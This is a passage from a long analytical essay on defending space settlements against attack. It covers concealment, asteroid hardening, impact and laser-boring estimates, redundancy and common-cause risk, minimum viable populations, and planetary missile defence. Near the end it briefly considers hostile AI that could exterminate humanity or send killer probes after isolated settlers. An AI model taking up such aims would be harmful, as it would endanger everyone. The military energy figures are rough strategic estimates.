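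Trade in goods is much harder to hide, because a freighter has to fire its engines both to leave and to arrive. The two sides could exchange cargo at an agreed place far from the habitat, but an enemy could follow the ship home or put a tracking device in the cargo. Trading partners may also want to know how many habitats their neighbour has and whether any are weapons. The MX planners also had to hide each missile while letting the Soviet Union verify the total, so their shelter design included view ports, although GAO thought these unnecessary.

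Millidge expected hidden settlements to be mostly self-sufficient, since people who trade little have less need to publish their orbits. They could still sell designs, software and scientific results by laser, but would have to make nearly everything else themselves, however expensive that was.

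## Hardening: how much protection rock and ice give

Once an attacker finds and hits a habitat, the people inside depend on hardening, which usually means a surrounding layer of rock or ice. That layer has to stop the shock of an impact, the heat of a beam, and radiation. If the settlers live inside an asteroid, a hard enough blow can also break up the asteroid.

### Breaking up an asteroid

Astronomers describe how well an asteroid resists impacts by its specific energy threshold, the impactor's kinetic energy divided by the target's mass. Benz and Asphaug, in *Catastrophic Disruptions Revisited*, ran 480 simulations of collisions with bodies of basalt and ice. They looked for the threshold Q at which the largest remnant, including fragments that gravity pulls back together, has half the original mass. Averaged over all angles of impact, their results fit

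Q = Q₀Rᵃ + BρRᵇ

where R is the target's radius in centimetres, ρ is its density in grams per cubic centimetre, and the other constants depend on the material and the speed. The first term represents the strength of the rock, which falls with size. The second represents gravity, which makes it harder for fragments to escape from a larger body. For basalt hit at 5 kilometres per second, Q₀ is 9 × 10⁷, B is 0.5, a is −0.36 and b is 1.36, which gives Q in ergs per gram (10,000 of these equal 1 joule per kilogram). The weakest bodies are about 300 metres across. *Collisional study of Hilda and quasi-Hilda asteroids* (2025) still uses these thresholds.

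The table applies the formula to basalt at 5 kilometres per second and ice at 3. The last column gives the width of an impactor of the same material that would carry enough energy.

| Target | Joules per kilogram | Total energy | Impactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basalt, 1 km across | 500 | 0.17 megatons | 35 metres |
| Basalt, 10 km | 7,700 | 2,600 megatons | 850 metres |
| Basalt, 100 km | 170,000 | 59 million megatons | 24 km |
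| Ice, 1 km | 115 | 0.013 megatons | 30 metres |
| Ice, 100 km | 30,000 | 3.5 million megatons | 19 km |

The smallest basalt body has a mass of about 10¹² kilograms. The largest has a million times that mass but takes over 300 million times as much energy to break up, an amount close to the energy of the Chicxulub impact. Breaking up a 1-kilometre ball of ice takes slightly less energy than the Hiroshima bomb released.

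Unlike these solid spheres, most asteroids between about 200 metres and 10 kilometres across are loose piles of rubble, according to *A dark matter hail* (2025), and their empty spaces make them harder to break up. Jutzi, Holsapple and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling asteroid collisions and impact processes*, explain that a shock crushes and heats porous rock as it passes, which uses up much of the shock's energy. But the material itself can be weak. *Physical Analysis of Bennu Samples Reveals Regolith Production by Collisional Disruption* (2026) reports that an imitation of the asteroid Bennu's rock broke at 724 joules per kilogram in the laboratory, well below the figure for some common stony meteorites.

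### Surviving inside it

An impact far too weak to disperse an asteroid could still kill the people living inside it. *Main Belt Asteroid Histories* (2020) estimates that dispersing a large asteroid takes about ten times as much energy as shattering it, so the shattering energy matters more to residents. Benz and Asphaug found that a collision strong enough to disperse half of a body more than about a kilometre in radius also shatters nearly all of the rest, which then settles back as rubble. In one head-on collision with a large icy body, the largest unbroken piece had less than 0.3% of the original mass.

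Research on bunkers gives another estimate. National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) calculates that a 300-kiloton warhead exploding a few metres underground could destroy bunkers down to about 200 metres, and a one-megaton warhead down to about 300 metres. These figures fit a cube-root rule, in which doubling the depth takes eight times the yield. If the rule is extended a very long way, reaching the centre of a 100-kilometre asteroid would take about 4.6 million megatons. This is surprisingly close to the energy needed to shatter the asteroid, which is about 5.9 million megatons, or a tenth of the energy in the table.

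By the bunker rule, reaching the centre of a 1-kilometre asteroid should take 4.6 megatons, but a slow, heavy impact could break up the whole asteroid with 0.17 megatons. Unlike the rock around a bunker on Earth, a small asteroid has no surrounding ground to hold it in place.

A light, fast projectile needs more energy than a heavy, slow one to do the same damage. According to Jutzi and colleagues, the damage from impactors of the same density depends on the impactor's radius multiplied by its speed raised to a power μ, which is about 0.55 for solid rock and 0.4 for moderately porous rock. The energy needed for the same damage therefore grows as speed to the power 2 − 3μ. Going from 5 kilometres per second to 30% of the speed of light would raise it about 30 times for solid rock and 2,500 times for porous rock. On that basis, a solid 1-kilometre asteroid would withstand up to about 5 megatons,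 more than a one-kilogram projectile carries at that speed. No experiment comes near such speeds, so this is only a rough guide. An attacker could choose a heavier, slower projectile, which would need less energy but give the residents more time to see it.

Digging deep is easier in an asteroid than on Earth because gravity is so weak. The pressure at the centre of a 100-kilometre asteroid is about 25 atmospheres, roughly the same as under 100 metres of rock on Earth. There are about 200 asteroids that large. If all eight billion people moved into them, each would hold 40 million, and an attacker would need about 5 × 10¹⁴ joules per person to shatter them all. That is more than ten times the figure for a planet and over a thousand times the figure for the 800,000 free-flying habitats in the earlier example. However, the attacker would have only 200 targets, all on known orbits.

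### Boring through with a beam

A beam can also remove the rock layer by layer. The time it takes is

t = ρdH / I

where ρ is the rock's density, d is the depth, H is the energy needed to vaporize a kilogram, and I is the beam's intensity. Lubin, Hughes and colleagues (2016), in *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense*, list heats of vaporization from 2.4 to 8.2 million joules per kilogram for minerals found in asteroids. Allowing 10 million to include heating the rock first, a beam of 10⁷ watts per square metre would take 250,000 seconds, or about three days, to bore through 100 metres of rock with a density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre. Ice is lighter and vaporizes more easily, so 100 metres of it would last only about seven and a half hours.

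Three days is probably an underestimate for rock. At 3,000 kelvin the surface would radiate away nearly half of the beam's power, which would stretch the time to more than five days. Rotation would roughly triple the boring time, because a beam from a fixed direction would heat each part of the equator only half the time and mostly at a slant. The residents could not gain much more by spinning faster. Lubin and colleagues calculate that a loose asteroid flies apart if it turns more than about once every two hours.

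Debris might protect the asteroid further. Vasile and Maddock (2012), in *Design of a Formation of Solar Pumped Lasers for Asteroid Deflection*, found that rock vapour could weaken the beams of lasers stationed near an asteroid by condensing on their optics. On their deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a film one micrometre thick would block 86% of the power. A distant attacker's optics would stay clean, but its beam would still have to cross the vapour cloud. If the beam covered the whole face of a 1-kilometre asteroid, each square metre could have about a kilogram of vapour in front of it, a thousand times as much material as in that film. However, vapour absorbs less light than a solid film, and the beam would boil away any dust that formed, so the benefit is uncertain.

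None of this would save an asteroid from an attacker who could focus a star's entire output on it. The beam would deliver enough energy to vaporize a 100-kilometre body in about 0.04 seconds.

Rock is much more useful against area fire. The sweeps considered earlier kept the beam on each patch of sky for 100 seconds, which would remove only about four centimetres of rock. Boring through 100 metres everywhere would take 2,500 times as much energy. An attacker using the full output of a Sun-like star would then need nearly 20 years to sweep the region between the orbits of Earth and Mars, up from less than three days. If the source of the beam was close enough, the defenders could find it and fire back in that time. Hardening and dispersal work far better together against a sweep than either does alone.

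### Radiation and shielding swarms

Burial stops most radiation easily. A metre of granite lets through only about six millionths of gamma rays with an energy of one million electronvolts, ignoring those that scatter. Very energetic particles are harder to stop. Ćirković and Vukotić (2016), in *Long-Term Prospects*, cite estimates that cosmic rays from a nearby stellar explosion could penetrate about three kilometres of Earth's crust before falling below 1% of their original strength.

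Ćirković and Vukotić propose protecting whole planets from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, extremely powerful flashes of radiation from dying or merging stars. Engineers would break up an icy body in the outer Solar System and use electromagnetic fields to hold the pieces in a swarm between the planet and the explosion. They would need a body 25 to 34 kilometres in radius, depending on the energy of the gamma rays, to cut the rays to a tenth across a disc twice Earth's width. The larger body, spread evenly over that disc, would make a layer only 32 centimetres thick. A layer of the same thickness for a habitat 300 metres across would weigh about 23,000 tonnes.

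Smaller swarms have also been proposed to protect O'Neill habitats and to defend against long-range radiation and particle weapons. The military use is much less convincing. The plan depends on predicting the date and direction of the explosion, and an attacker would try to conceal both. A swarm covers only one side, and it needs engines or fields to stay in line as the habitat orbits. It would also give little protection against a laser, since a beam of 10⁷ watts per square metre would boil away 32 centimetres of ice in about 100 seconds.

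### What has to stay outside

A buried habitat still needs radiators, docks and antennas on the surface, solar panels if it has no reactor, and openings that connect them to the interior. In June 2025 the United States used such openings to attack Fordow, an Iranian nuclear site that Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) describes as some 300 feet (90 metres) underground. A military briefing published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) shows a main exhaust shaft with a smaller ventilation shaft on either side. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete a few days before the attack. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the first bomb removed the cap and four more were aimed down the main shaft. This account comes from the attacker, and it is better evidence of how the bombs were meant to get in than of how much damage they did. American planners had studied the site for more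 than 15 years, and attackers with good telescopes could study a habitat's openings for just as long.

Radiators are the hardest part to do without. At room temperature they give off about 400 watts per square metre, so a beam of 10⁷ watts per square metre would overwhelm them immediately, and even a 100-second sweep could destroy them. The rock could then absorb the habitat's waste heat for a while. In *Colder Wars*, Branwen notes that a planet's defenders can use the oceans as a heat sink and that an asteroid offers some of the same advantage. Ten thousand people producing 100 megawatts of heat would take more than three years to warm a 1-kilometre asteroid by 10 kelvin if they could spread the heat evenly. But heat travels only about six metres through solid rock in a year, so they would need pipes throughout the asteroid to distribute it.

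A simpler precaution would be to keep a second set of radiators underground and deploy it after the attack. At the 25 kilograms per kilowatt that Lubin and colleagues assume for spacecraft, a full set would weigh about 2,500 tonnes, a tiny fraction of the rock's mass. The residents could also bury their reactor and store spare antennas. Recovery would be harder if the attacker kept firing, because the replacement radiators and antennas would have to go on the surface.

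### Mass against mobility

A hardened habitat needs more propellant and energy to dodge because its engines have to move the shield as well as the people. With ion engines, a million-tonne habitat uses about 33 tonnes of propellant to change its velocity by 1 metre per second. A 1-kilometre asteroid needs about 47,000 tonnes for the same change, and its engines would have to put 5 megatons of energy into the exhaust, as much as its residents use in nearly seven years. Lubin and colleagues prefer a laser to deflect a 325-metre asteroid from Earth, partly because an ion beam would need about 72 tonnes of xenon over 15 years to change the asteroid's velocity by only about 3 centimetres per second.

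A moving habitat can still carry some armour. Each metre of rock around a sphere 300 metres across adds about 700,000 tonnes and takes the beam another 42 minutes to remove. Ten metres would make a million-tonne habitat eight times as heavy and protect it for seven hours. The first metre is probably the most worthwhile, because it would force a sweeping attacker to spend 25 times as long on each patch of sky, and residents may need much of that mass anyway to stop cosmic rays.

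The next table compares the main choices. Strike energies for the Moon and Earth come from the bunker rule, and the boring times ignore Earth's atmosphere and heat lost by radiation.

| Shelter | Time to bore through | Strike that could kill the residents | Propellant for 1 metre per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flying habitat, 10 centimetres of steel | under 2 minutes | well under 1 megaton | 33 tonnes |
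| Centre of a 1 km asteroid | 2 weeks | 0.17 megatons if slow and heavy | 47,000 tonnes |
| 700 metres down on Earth | 3 weeks | 13 megatons | cannot dodge |
| 10 km down on the Moon | 10 months | 37,000 megatons | cannot dodge |
| Centre of a 100 km asteroid | 4 years | about 5 million megatons | 47 billion tonnes |

A 1-kilometre asteroid protects well against beams and radiation but looks like a poor compromise against impacts, because it is far too heavy to dodge and not much harder to destroy than a free-flying habitat. Settlers relying on rock should choose a large body and dig several kilometres down, while those relying on mobility should carry only a thin shield.

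Deep shelters on Earth would protect people against a single large impact better than the table suggests. Most of the bunkers the National Research Council describes are less than 250 metres deep, so a one-megaton warhead aimed at one of them would probably destroy it. But the bunker rule suggests that even an impact with the energy of Chicxulub would crush tunnels only within about 125 kilometres of the impact site. Even if the true distance were ten times greater, the danger zone would cover only about 1% of Earth's surface. People in shelters elsewhere could escape the heat of the falling debris, but they would need enough stored food for several years of weak sunlight.

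## Redundancy: independent failure and recovery after losses

Mobility, concealment and hardening each improve a single habitat's chances of surviving an attack, but how the survivors fare afterward also depends on what the destroyed habitats supplied to them. If a thousand dispersed habitats lost their only chip factory, they would all eventually die unless they could build another before their chips wore out.

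Spare parts give a settlement time to recover. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, gives an example with 20 machines, each of which fails about once in 30 years. The settlement needs eight spares to have a 99% chance of getting through five years without deliveries. If it can make or repair the part within about five weeks, it needs only one.

### Self-sufficiency in 2026

A settlement is self-sufficient if it can keep its people healthy, raise new generations and replace its equipment without essential imports. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, would measure progress by the share of each essential product that a settlement makes itself, its deliveries from Earth per resident, and the longest interruption in supplies it has shown it can survive. The share of total mass made locally is misleading, because a factory that makes 99% of its own mass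 may still depend completely on Earth for the rest, such as electronics, seals, catalysts and drugs.

No space habitat is close to self-sufficiency in 2026. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously for more than 25 years, and its equipment recovers about 98% of the water it collects, but they still rely on deliveries from Earth. In 2023, 54 of 91 medicines aboard with shelf-life records had a labelled life of three years or less. Ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, so a colony that missed one delivery would have to last about 52 months between deliveries.

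NASA's next planned Moon landing, in early 2028, would put two astronauts on the surface for about a week. Turyshev considers supplied lunar outposts plausible within 10 to 20 years, but gives no date for a population that could survive without Earth. Such a population would face industrial problems, and nobody knows whether people can bear and raise healthy children in low gravity.

### Independent losses and common causes

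Suppose each of N habitats has a probability p of destruction, independently of the others. The chance of losing them all is pᴺ. With 1,000 habitats and p at 50%, that is about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is zero for any practical purpose. Now add a probability c of a common-cause failure that kills everyone. The chance of total loss becomes

P = c + (1 − c)pᴺ

| Habitats | Total loss, independent failures only | Total loss with a 1% common cause |
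|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 1.0% |

With seven habitats, independent losses already contribute less than the common cause does to the risk of losing everyone. Building another 993 would save many lives in most attacks but would hardly change that risk. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) lists redundancy as an advantage of keeping a population in many separate bodies, but this advantage holds only to the extent that c is small.

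Habitats can also share a risk without sharing any equipment. Suppose nobody knows how well the attacker's weapon works, and its chance of destroying any given habitat could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. Each habitat still has a 50% chance of surviving on average, but the chance of losing all 1,000 rises to one in 1,001, because the weapon may turn out to work almost every time. If rebuilding takes at least 100 surviving habitats, the chance of having too few is about 10%, whereas it would be practically zero if the weapon's chance of destroying each habitat were known to be 50%.

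Defenders can lower c by making habitats different from one another. Turyshev argues that planners should not treat identical units as independent if the same contamination or software defect could disable them all. Suppose the 1,000 habitats belong to four groups with nothing vital in common, and each group has a 1% chance of an event that destroys all its habitats. The chance of losing all four groups is one in 100 million. But if all four also relied on one thing with a 0.1% chance of fatal failure, the risk would rise to about 0.1%.

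Experience is a poor guide to c. Turyshev calculates that it takes about 30,000 habitat-years without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that a habitat's yearly risk is below one in 10,000. A thousand habitats would accumulate that in 30 years. But a common-cause event would hit them all together, so they would provide only 30 years of evidence about such events, enough to rule out those that happen more than about once a decade.

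Still, an event can reach every habitat without killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a failure can spread is much easier than showing that humanity could never recover from it. If a software fault stopped the air-processing machines in every habitat at once, the crews would probably have a few days to restart them by hand. In Turyshev's example of 1,000 people sealed in 100,000 cubic metres of air, carbon dioxide would reach ten times its starting level in about 16 hours, but oxygen would take nearly five days to fall by about a seventh.

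Variety among the settlers also helps. Wright and colleagues call it the "monocultural fallacy" to explain why aliens have not visited Earth by assuming that they all behave alike. An explanation such as "they all destroy themselves" has to apply to every species. Similarly, a computer virus that killed every human would have to kill even the people who refused to connect their computers to anyone else's.

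### The recovery threshold

Survivors also have to rebuild faster than the attacker destroys. If N settlements multiply at a rate r and the attacker destroys a fixed number a each year, their number changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN − a

New settlements exactly replace losses when N = a/r, where N is the number of settlements, a is the number lost each year and r is the annual growth rate. With growth of 2% a year and ten losses a year, the threshold is 500. A civilization that starts with 600 settlements will have about 1,000 after 80 years, while one that starts with 400 will lose them all in about the same time.

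The threshold is far higher against a fast attacker. A thousand successful shots a day would destroy 365,000 habitats a year, and the defenders would need more than 18 million habitats, growing at 2% a year, to keep up. If they had 800,000, new construction would delay the loss of the last habitat by only 18 days. If the attacker instead struck once and then ran out of weapons, defenders who had lost 99% of their habitats could return to the original number in about 230 years.

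Losses may grow with the number of settlements, for instance if some attackers come from the settlements themselves. If attacks destroy a fixed share b of settlements each year, the number of settlements rises when r, the growth rate before losses, is greater than b and falls when r is smaller, regardless of the starting number. With b at 5% and r at 2%, 800,000 habitats would dwindle to one in about 450 years. If losses rise with the square of the number of settlements, as they might if any two can go to war, the number levels off where growth and losses balance.

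Growth of 2% a year would be hard to sustain. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) argues that life support sets a hard limit on a space settlement's population. Once settlements reach that limit, the civilization can grow only by building more habitats. Turyshev calculates that 1,000 residents need about 13 births a year to replace themselves and 23 to grow by 1%. Growing by 2% would take about 33, roughly twice the world's present birth rate. Even at 1% growth, the settlers would need about 1.8 tonnes of replacement and additional equipment per resident each year.

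An attack would probably lower r as well, because the survivors would lose suppliers and customers. If growth fell from 2% to 1%, the threshold in the first example would double to 1,000. A civilization with 800 settlements, which had been outgrowing its losses, would begin to shrink.

### How many people

Published estimates of the smallest viable group range from 22 people to tens of thousands, mostly because researchers have used different tests of success. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulated Mars colonies over 28 years and counted one as stable if its population stayed at ten or more, or quickly returned to ten after falling below it. The minimum was 22, according to the review *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth*. Twenty-eight years is about one generation, so the result is weak evidence about permanent survival.

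*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* estimates that a Mars settlement needs at least 110 people, based on the hours of work that survival requires and the hours that settlers have. It cites genetic simulations by Marin and Beluffi that put the minimum at 98. *World ships* (2020) notes that such a small figure assumes very strict rules about who may have children together. According to *Mars Colonization*, the astronomer Chris Impey puts the minimum for long-term survival at 5,000. Estimates for ships that would take generations to reach another star go up to 44,000. *World ships* attributes much of the disagreement to the researchers' backgrounds. Some wanted the smallest possible crew, to save mass, while the anthropologist Cameron Smith started from real human populations, which always have links to thousands of other people.

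Geneticists work with the effective population size, Nₑ. This is the number of breeding adults in an idealized population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one does. After G generations, the added inbreeding is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/2Nₑ)ᴳ

Keeping F below 5% for 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, takes an effective size of about 390, and keeping it below 1% takes about 1,990. Turyshev gives these as illustrations and says neither is a safety limit. Conservation biologists often use a minimum of 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep a population adaptable. Some want to double both figures, according to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters. The actual headcount has to be considerably larger than the effective size, because it includes children and old people, and some adults have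 many more children than others.

By most of these estimates, a single surviving habitat of 10,000 people would be enough to continue the species, but it is much less certain that those people could keep the habitat's machines running.

### How much industry

Nobody has a comparable estimate for the smallest complete industry. Turyshev models 1,000 residents who make their own replacement equipment, and finds that this raises their average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. That is about 20 kilowatts per person, twice the figure used earlier to estimate a habitat's waste heat. But the model does not show that 1,000 people could run a chip factory or make their own medicines. They would also be short of workers. Staffing one job around the clock takes nearly five full-time workers, so 100 such jobs would occupy almost half the residents.

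Putting a full set of factories in each habitat also makes recovery more likely. Suppose a civilization needs 100 kinds of factory and has ten of each, and every habitat has an independent, even chance of surviving an attack. If each factory is in a different habitat, the chance that at least one of every kind survives is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰⁰, or about 91%. If ten habitats each have a full set, the chance that at least one set survives intact is 99.9%. The survivors would also not have to find each other and ship parts between damaged habitats.

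However, an attacker who knew which ten habitats had full sets would aim at those first, so the defenders would have to hide them or build many more. Against an attack that destroys 99% of habitats at random, about 460 would need a full set to keep the risk of losing every set below 1%. To survive losses that heavy, a civilization would therefore need a large share of its habitats to be able to function without the others.

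### What backups could restore

Knowledge is the easiest thing to duplicate. In *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022) propose an archive on the Moon, updated by laser link. They estimate that 30 million books and 84.5 million journal articles would take up about 145 terabytes, which would fit on a few of today's largest hard drives. With films, satellite images and the genomes of known species, the total is about 11,000 terabytes, small enough that every habitat could keep a complete library.

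A library would not contain skills that nobody has written down, so Ezell and colleagues want to record undocumented technical processes. They also suggest that survivors may need physical samples such as crops. They acknowledge that recovery would still depend on self-sufficient settlers with energy, factories and spacecraft.

Frozen embryos could restore genetic diversity to a small group of survivors, but Turyshev points out that they would still need freezing equipment, pregnancy, healthy development and care. Wright and colleagues mention starships that would carry only embryos, reproductive cells or genetic data, with machines to gestate and raise the children, and they see no physical law against building one. Since no such machines exist, embryos are useful only to a group that includes women willing and able to carry them. Even then, a group of 100 growing at 2% a year would take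 about 230 years to reach 10,000.

AI systems could make up for missing expertise, because each habitat could store a system able to run every factory. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) extends this idea to AI-run industry and computing backups around other stars. It argues that the backups would use only a tiny fraction of such a civilization's energy, so almost any risk of catastrophe would justify them. If machines could raise the growth rate of settlements from 2% to 20%, the recovery threshold in the first example would fall from 500 to 50.

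But AI systems need working chips, which are among the hardest products for a small settlement to make. Identical copies would also share every flaw, so storing the same system in 10,000 habitats could create a new common cause of failure. The same would be true of human minds running as software, which nobody yet knows how to make. If people could keep copies of their minds elsewhere, they might survive a strike on their habitat, though they would lose any memories formed since the last copy. Philosophers disagree about whether the restored copy would be the same person.

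### Whether settling space lowers the risk enough

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that space settlement would soon make humanity much safer. He is criticizing the "time of perils" hypothesis, which is that the risk of extinction is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Settlements would protect people from natural disasters, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the natural risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six, so eliminating the natural risk would lower the total only from 16.67% to 16.66%.

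Most of the remaining risk comes from human technology, and Thorstad finds it hard to imagine an engineered disease or a hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth but not reach a colony on Mars. Such threats are harder to protect against through settlement because they can spread. An asteroid that somebody deliberately aimed at Earth would also be a human-made risk, but it could not spread to Mars.

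Matthew Rendall, a political scientist, replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that harmful software or ideas need a receiver as well as a sender. Some groups would settle space to get away from everyone else and would cut off contact. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive this way for humanity to have a long future. If each of ten settlements had an independent 10% chance of isolating itself successfully, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%.

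Readers of Rendall's post objected that a hostile AI could send killer probes, which need no receiver, and that current spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thinks an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that defenders who saw the probes coming would probably have the advantage. Another reader doubted that settlements could do without manufactured goods from Earth. This seems the more serious problem, because a settlement that cuts off contact also loses its supply of spare parts, so Rendall's hermits would need a complete industry of their own. They could manage with less if, as a third reader suggested, they only had to outlast a temporary disaster and then return to Earth.

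According to a comment on Thorstad's forum post, *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, if parts of humanity survive or die independently, the chance that all of them die falls exponentially as their number grows. Most of the remaining risk then comes from causes they share. Thorstad replied that humanity can escape eventual extinction only if the risk keeps falling indefinitely, exponentially or faster in most models. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the risks in all future centuries need only add up to a finite total. But a constant risk from a shared cause would still eventually lead to extinction. If that risk, c, were 1% per century, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000, however many habitats it built.

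In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall argues that nobody should be sure the risk is constant. Rendall sees a 5% or 10% chance that something, possibly space settlement, will secure humanity's long-run survival, which would count for far more than a chance of one in 23,000. When a reader asked where the 5% came from, Rendall called it a subjective judgement. Rendall is right about the uncertainty, but that is not evidence that settlement in particular would work. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* defends a claim about the very long run, which could be true even if settlements did not reduce the risk in the next few centuries.

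Turyshev proposes a stricter test, which counts only a refuge's benefit against a specified threat, after allowing for when it will be ready, what it shares with Earth, what it costs and what else the money could do. Suppose there is a 1% chance, spread evenly over the next century, that everyone on Earth will die, and a refuge would have a 90% chance of surviving if that happened. A refuge ready today would lower the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points, but one that took 30 years to become self-sufficient would lower it by only 0.63 points.

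The refuge also has to do better than the alternatives. Suppose a measure on Earth would prevent half of these extinctions, and the refuge would cost more than that measure by a thousandth of the value placed on avoiding extinction. A refuge with a 90% chance of surviving would be worth the extra cost only if the threat had more than a 0.25% chance of happening. With a 60% chance of surviving, that threshold would rise to 1%. With a 50% chance or less, the extra money would buy no additional safety.

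A refuge's chance of surviving a planet-scale weapon depends heavily on what the attacker wants. A self-sufficient Mars colony might well survive a war in which somebody diverted an asteroid into Earth. It would be much less likely to survive an attacker who meant to kill every human, because that attacker would target Mars too.

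## Defending a single planet instead

Turyshev's test for a refuge includes comparing it with other uses of the same money. Against planet-scale weapons, the obvious alternative is to actively defend the planet where nearly everyone already lives.

### What a planet offers its defenders

*Colder Wars* is pessimistic about defending planets but concedes that they have several advantages. Defenders can see attackers coming from far away, and can dig in far more deeply than a ship can armour itself. They can cool their lasers with the oceans, and build bigger weapons with longer range because they don't have to carry them anywhere. Branwen accepts that telescopes linked to a massive laser would beat any plausible attacking fleet.

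Lasers are much easier to cool on a planet than in space. A laser that emits one terawatt and wastes another as heat would need about 2,200 square kilometres of room-temperature radiator in space. On Earth, a year of its waste heat would warm the oceans by about six millionths of a degree. The laser would use a tenth as much power as humanity does today, or the whole supply of 20,000 habitats with 10,000 people each. However, clouds block lasers on the ground, and each laser can aim at only half the sky, so many would probably have to go in orbit or on the Moon, where the oceans can't cool them.

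Wiblin counts short communication distances and local industry among a defender's main strengths, and a planet has the advantage over a swarm in both. An order can reach the far side of Earth in less than a tenth of a second, while in the earlier example it takes about a second to travel between neighbouring habitats and up to 25 minutes to cross the swarm.

A planet is also a single place to guard, but an attack can come from any direction. If each defensive station covers a circle a million kilometres in radius, a shell one light-minute from Earth takes about 1,300 stations, and a shell one light-hour away takes 4.7 million. If the larger shell were centred on the Sun, it would also enclose every habitat inside the orbit of Mars. Guarding a single place therefore helps mainly with close defence, where dispersal gives the defender more ground to cover, as Abt found for cities.

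### When one leak is enough

Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives the chance that a defence stops every weapon in an attack as

P = Kᵂ

where K is the chance of stopping each weapon and W is the number of weapons. If K is 99.9% and W is 1,000, P is about 37%. A planet that one hit would kill therefore has a 63% chance of dying. If the same 1,000 weapons went to 1,000 habitats, one each, the defenders would lose one habitat on average. The table assumes eight billion people and independent failures.

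| Where people live | Chance of stopping each weapon | Expected deaths | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 99.9% | 5.1 billion | 63% |
| One planet | 99.99% | 760 million | 9.5% |
| One planet | 99.9999% | 8 million | 0.1% |
| 1,000 habitats | 99.9% | 8 million | practically zero |
| 1,000 habitats | 50% | 4 billion | practically zero |

Habitats that stop only half the weapons have fewer expected deaths and a lower risk of extinction than a planet that stops 99.9%. The planet has fewer expected deaths only if its chance of stopping every weapon is higher than the habitats' chance of stopping a single one. To do better than habitats that stop half, it would have to stop more than 99.93%. Its risk of extinction cannot be as low as theirs unless the habitats share a common cause of failure.

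If some people in deep shelters could survive two hits, the risk of extinction at 99.9% would fall from 63% to 8%, the chance of three or more hits. Expected deaths would remain in the billions.

The chance of survival also depends on whether defences fail independently or together. Suppose the planet's defence has a 0.1% chance of breaking down completely and otherwise works perfectly. Each weapon still has a 0.1% chance of getting through, but the planet now survives 99.9% of the time. For habitats, the same change leaves expected deaths at 8 million and raises the risk of extinction from practically nothing to 0.1%.

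In the table, the attacker also has the same number of weapons in both cases, which favours the habitats. In the earlier example, the energy of one planet-killing projectile could launch 90 one-kilogram projectiles at each of 800,000 habitats. If the habitats stopped half of these projectiles, none would survive. They would have to stop about 86% for even one habitat to be likely to survive. A planet with a 99.9% chance of stopping its one large projectile would be much safer. If the smallest workable projectile weighs 100 kilograms, the attacker gets only 700,000 shots at the same speed, and habitats that stop half would lose 3.5 billion people but avoid extinction. Dispersal is therefore better if the attacker is limited by the number of weapons, but a planet may be better if the attacker is limited only by energy and can divide it freely.

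### How good defences have been

Stopping 99.9% looks easy on paper. In Wilkening's model, a defender who fires n interceptors at each weapon has

K = T[1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

where k is the chance that one interceptor succeeds and T is the chance that nothing goes wrong for all of them at once, such as mistaking a warhead for a decoy. With k at 80% and no shared failures, five interceptors per weapon are enough. But if T is 99%, no number of interceptors can raise K above 99%, and the chance of stopping all 1,000 weapons is at most one in 23,000.

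The value of k can also turn out much lower than engineers expect. American designers in the 1990s hoped for 80% to 85%, but Wilkening puts the Patriot interceptor's success rate in the 1991 Gulf War at 9% to 25%, and possibly less. Badly built Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved in flight, which unintentionally confused the defence.

Defences did far better in the 2026 war with Iran. By late March, American, Israeli and Arab forces had intercepted more than 90% of roughly 4,200 missiles and drones, according to JINSA (2026), a Washington institute that favours close US–Israeli defence ties. At a 90% interception rate, though, an attack by 50 weapons would still have a 99.5% chance of getting at least one through. According to JINSA findings reported by the Jerusalem Post, the share of ballistic missiles hitting populated areas of Israel rose from 3% in the first two weeks to about 27% in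 the next ten days, mostly because Iran used more cluster warheads. Iran also stretched the defences by spreading its fire across the region, and its weapons cost a fraction of what the interceptors did. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* later put American stocks at under 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 of the longer-range THAAD.

Those weapons were not nuclear, so the defenders could tolerate some hits. Against nuclear missiles, a defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) reports that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence without showing that it can stop even one long-range missile under realistic conditions. Lamb and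 Grego also led the Physical Society's study, so the two sources are not independent. This evidence doesn't show what a much richer civilization could do with lasers, but 99.9% is an ambitious assumption.

### Branwen's case for striking first

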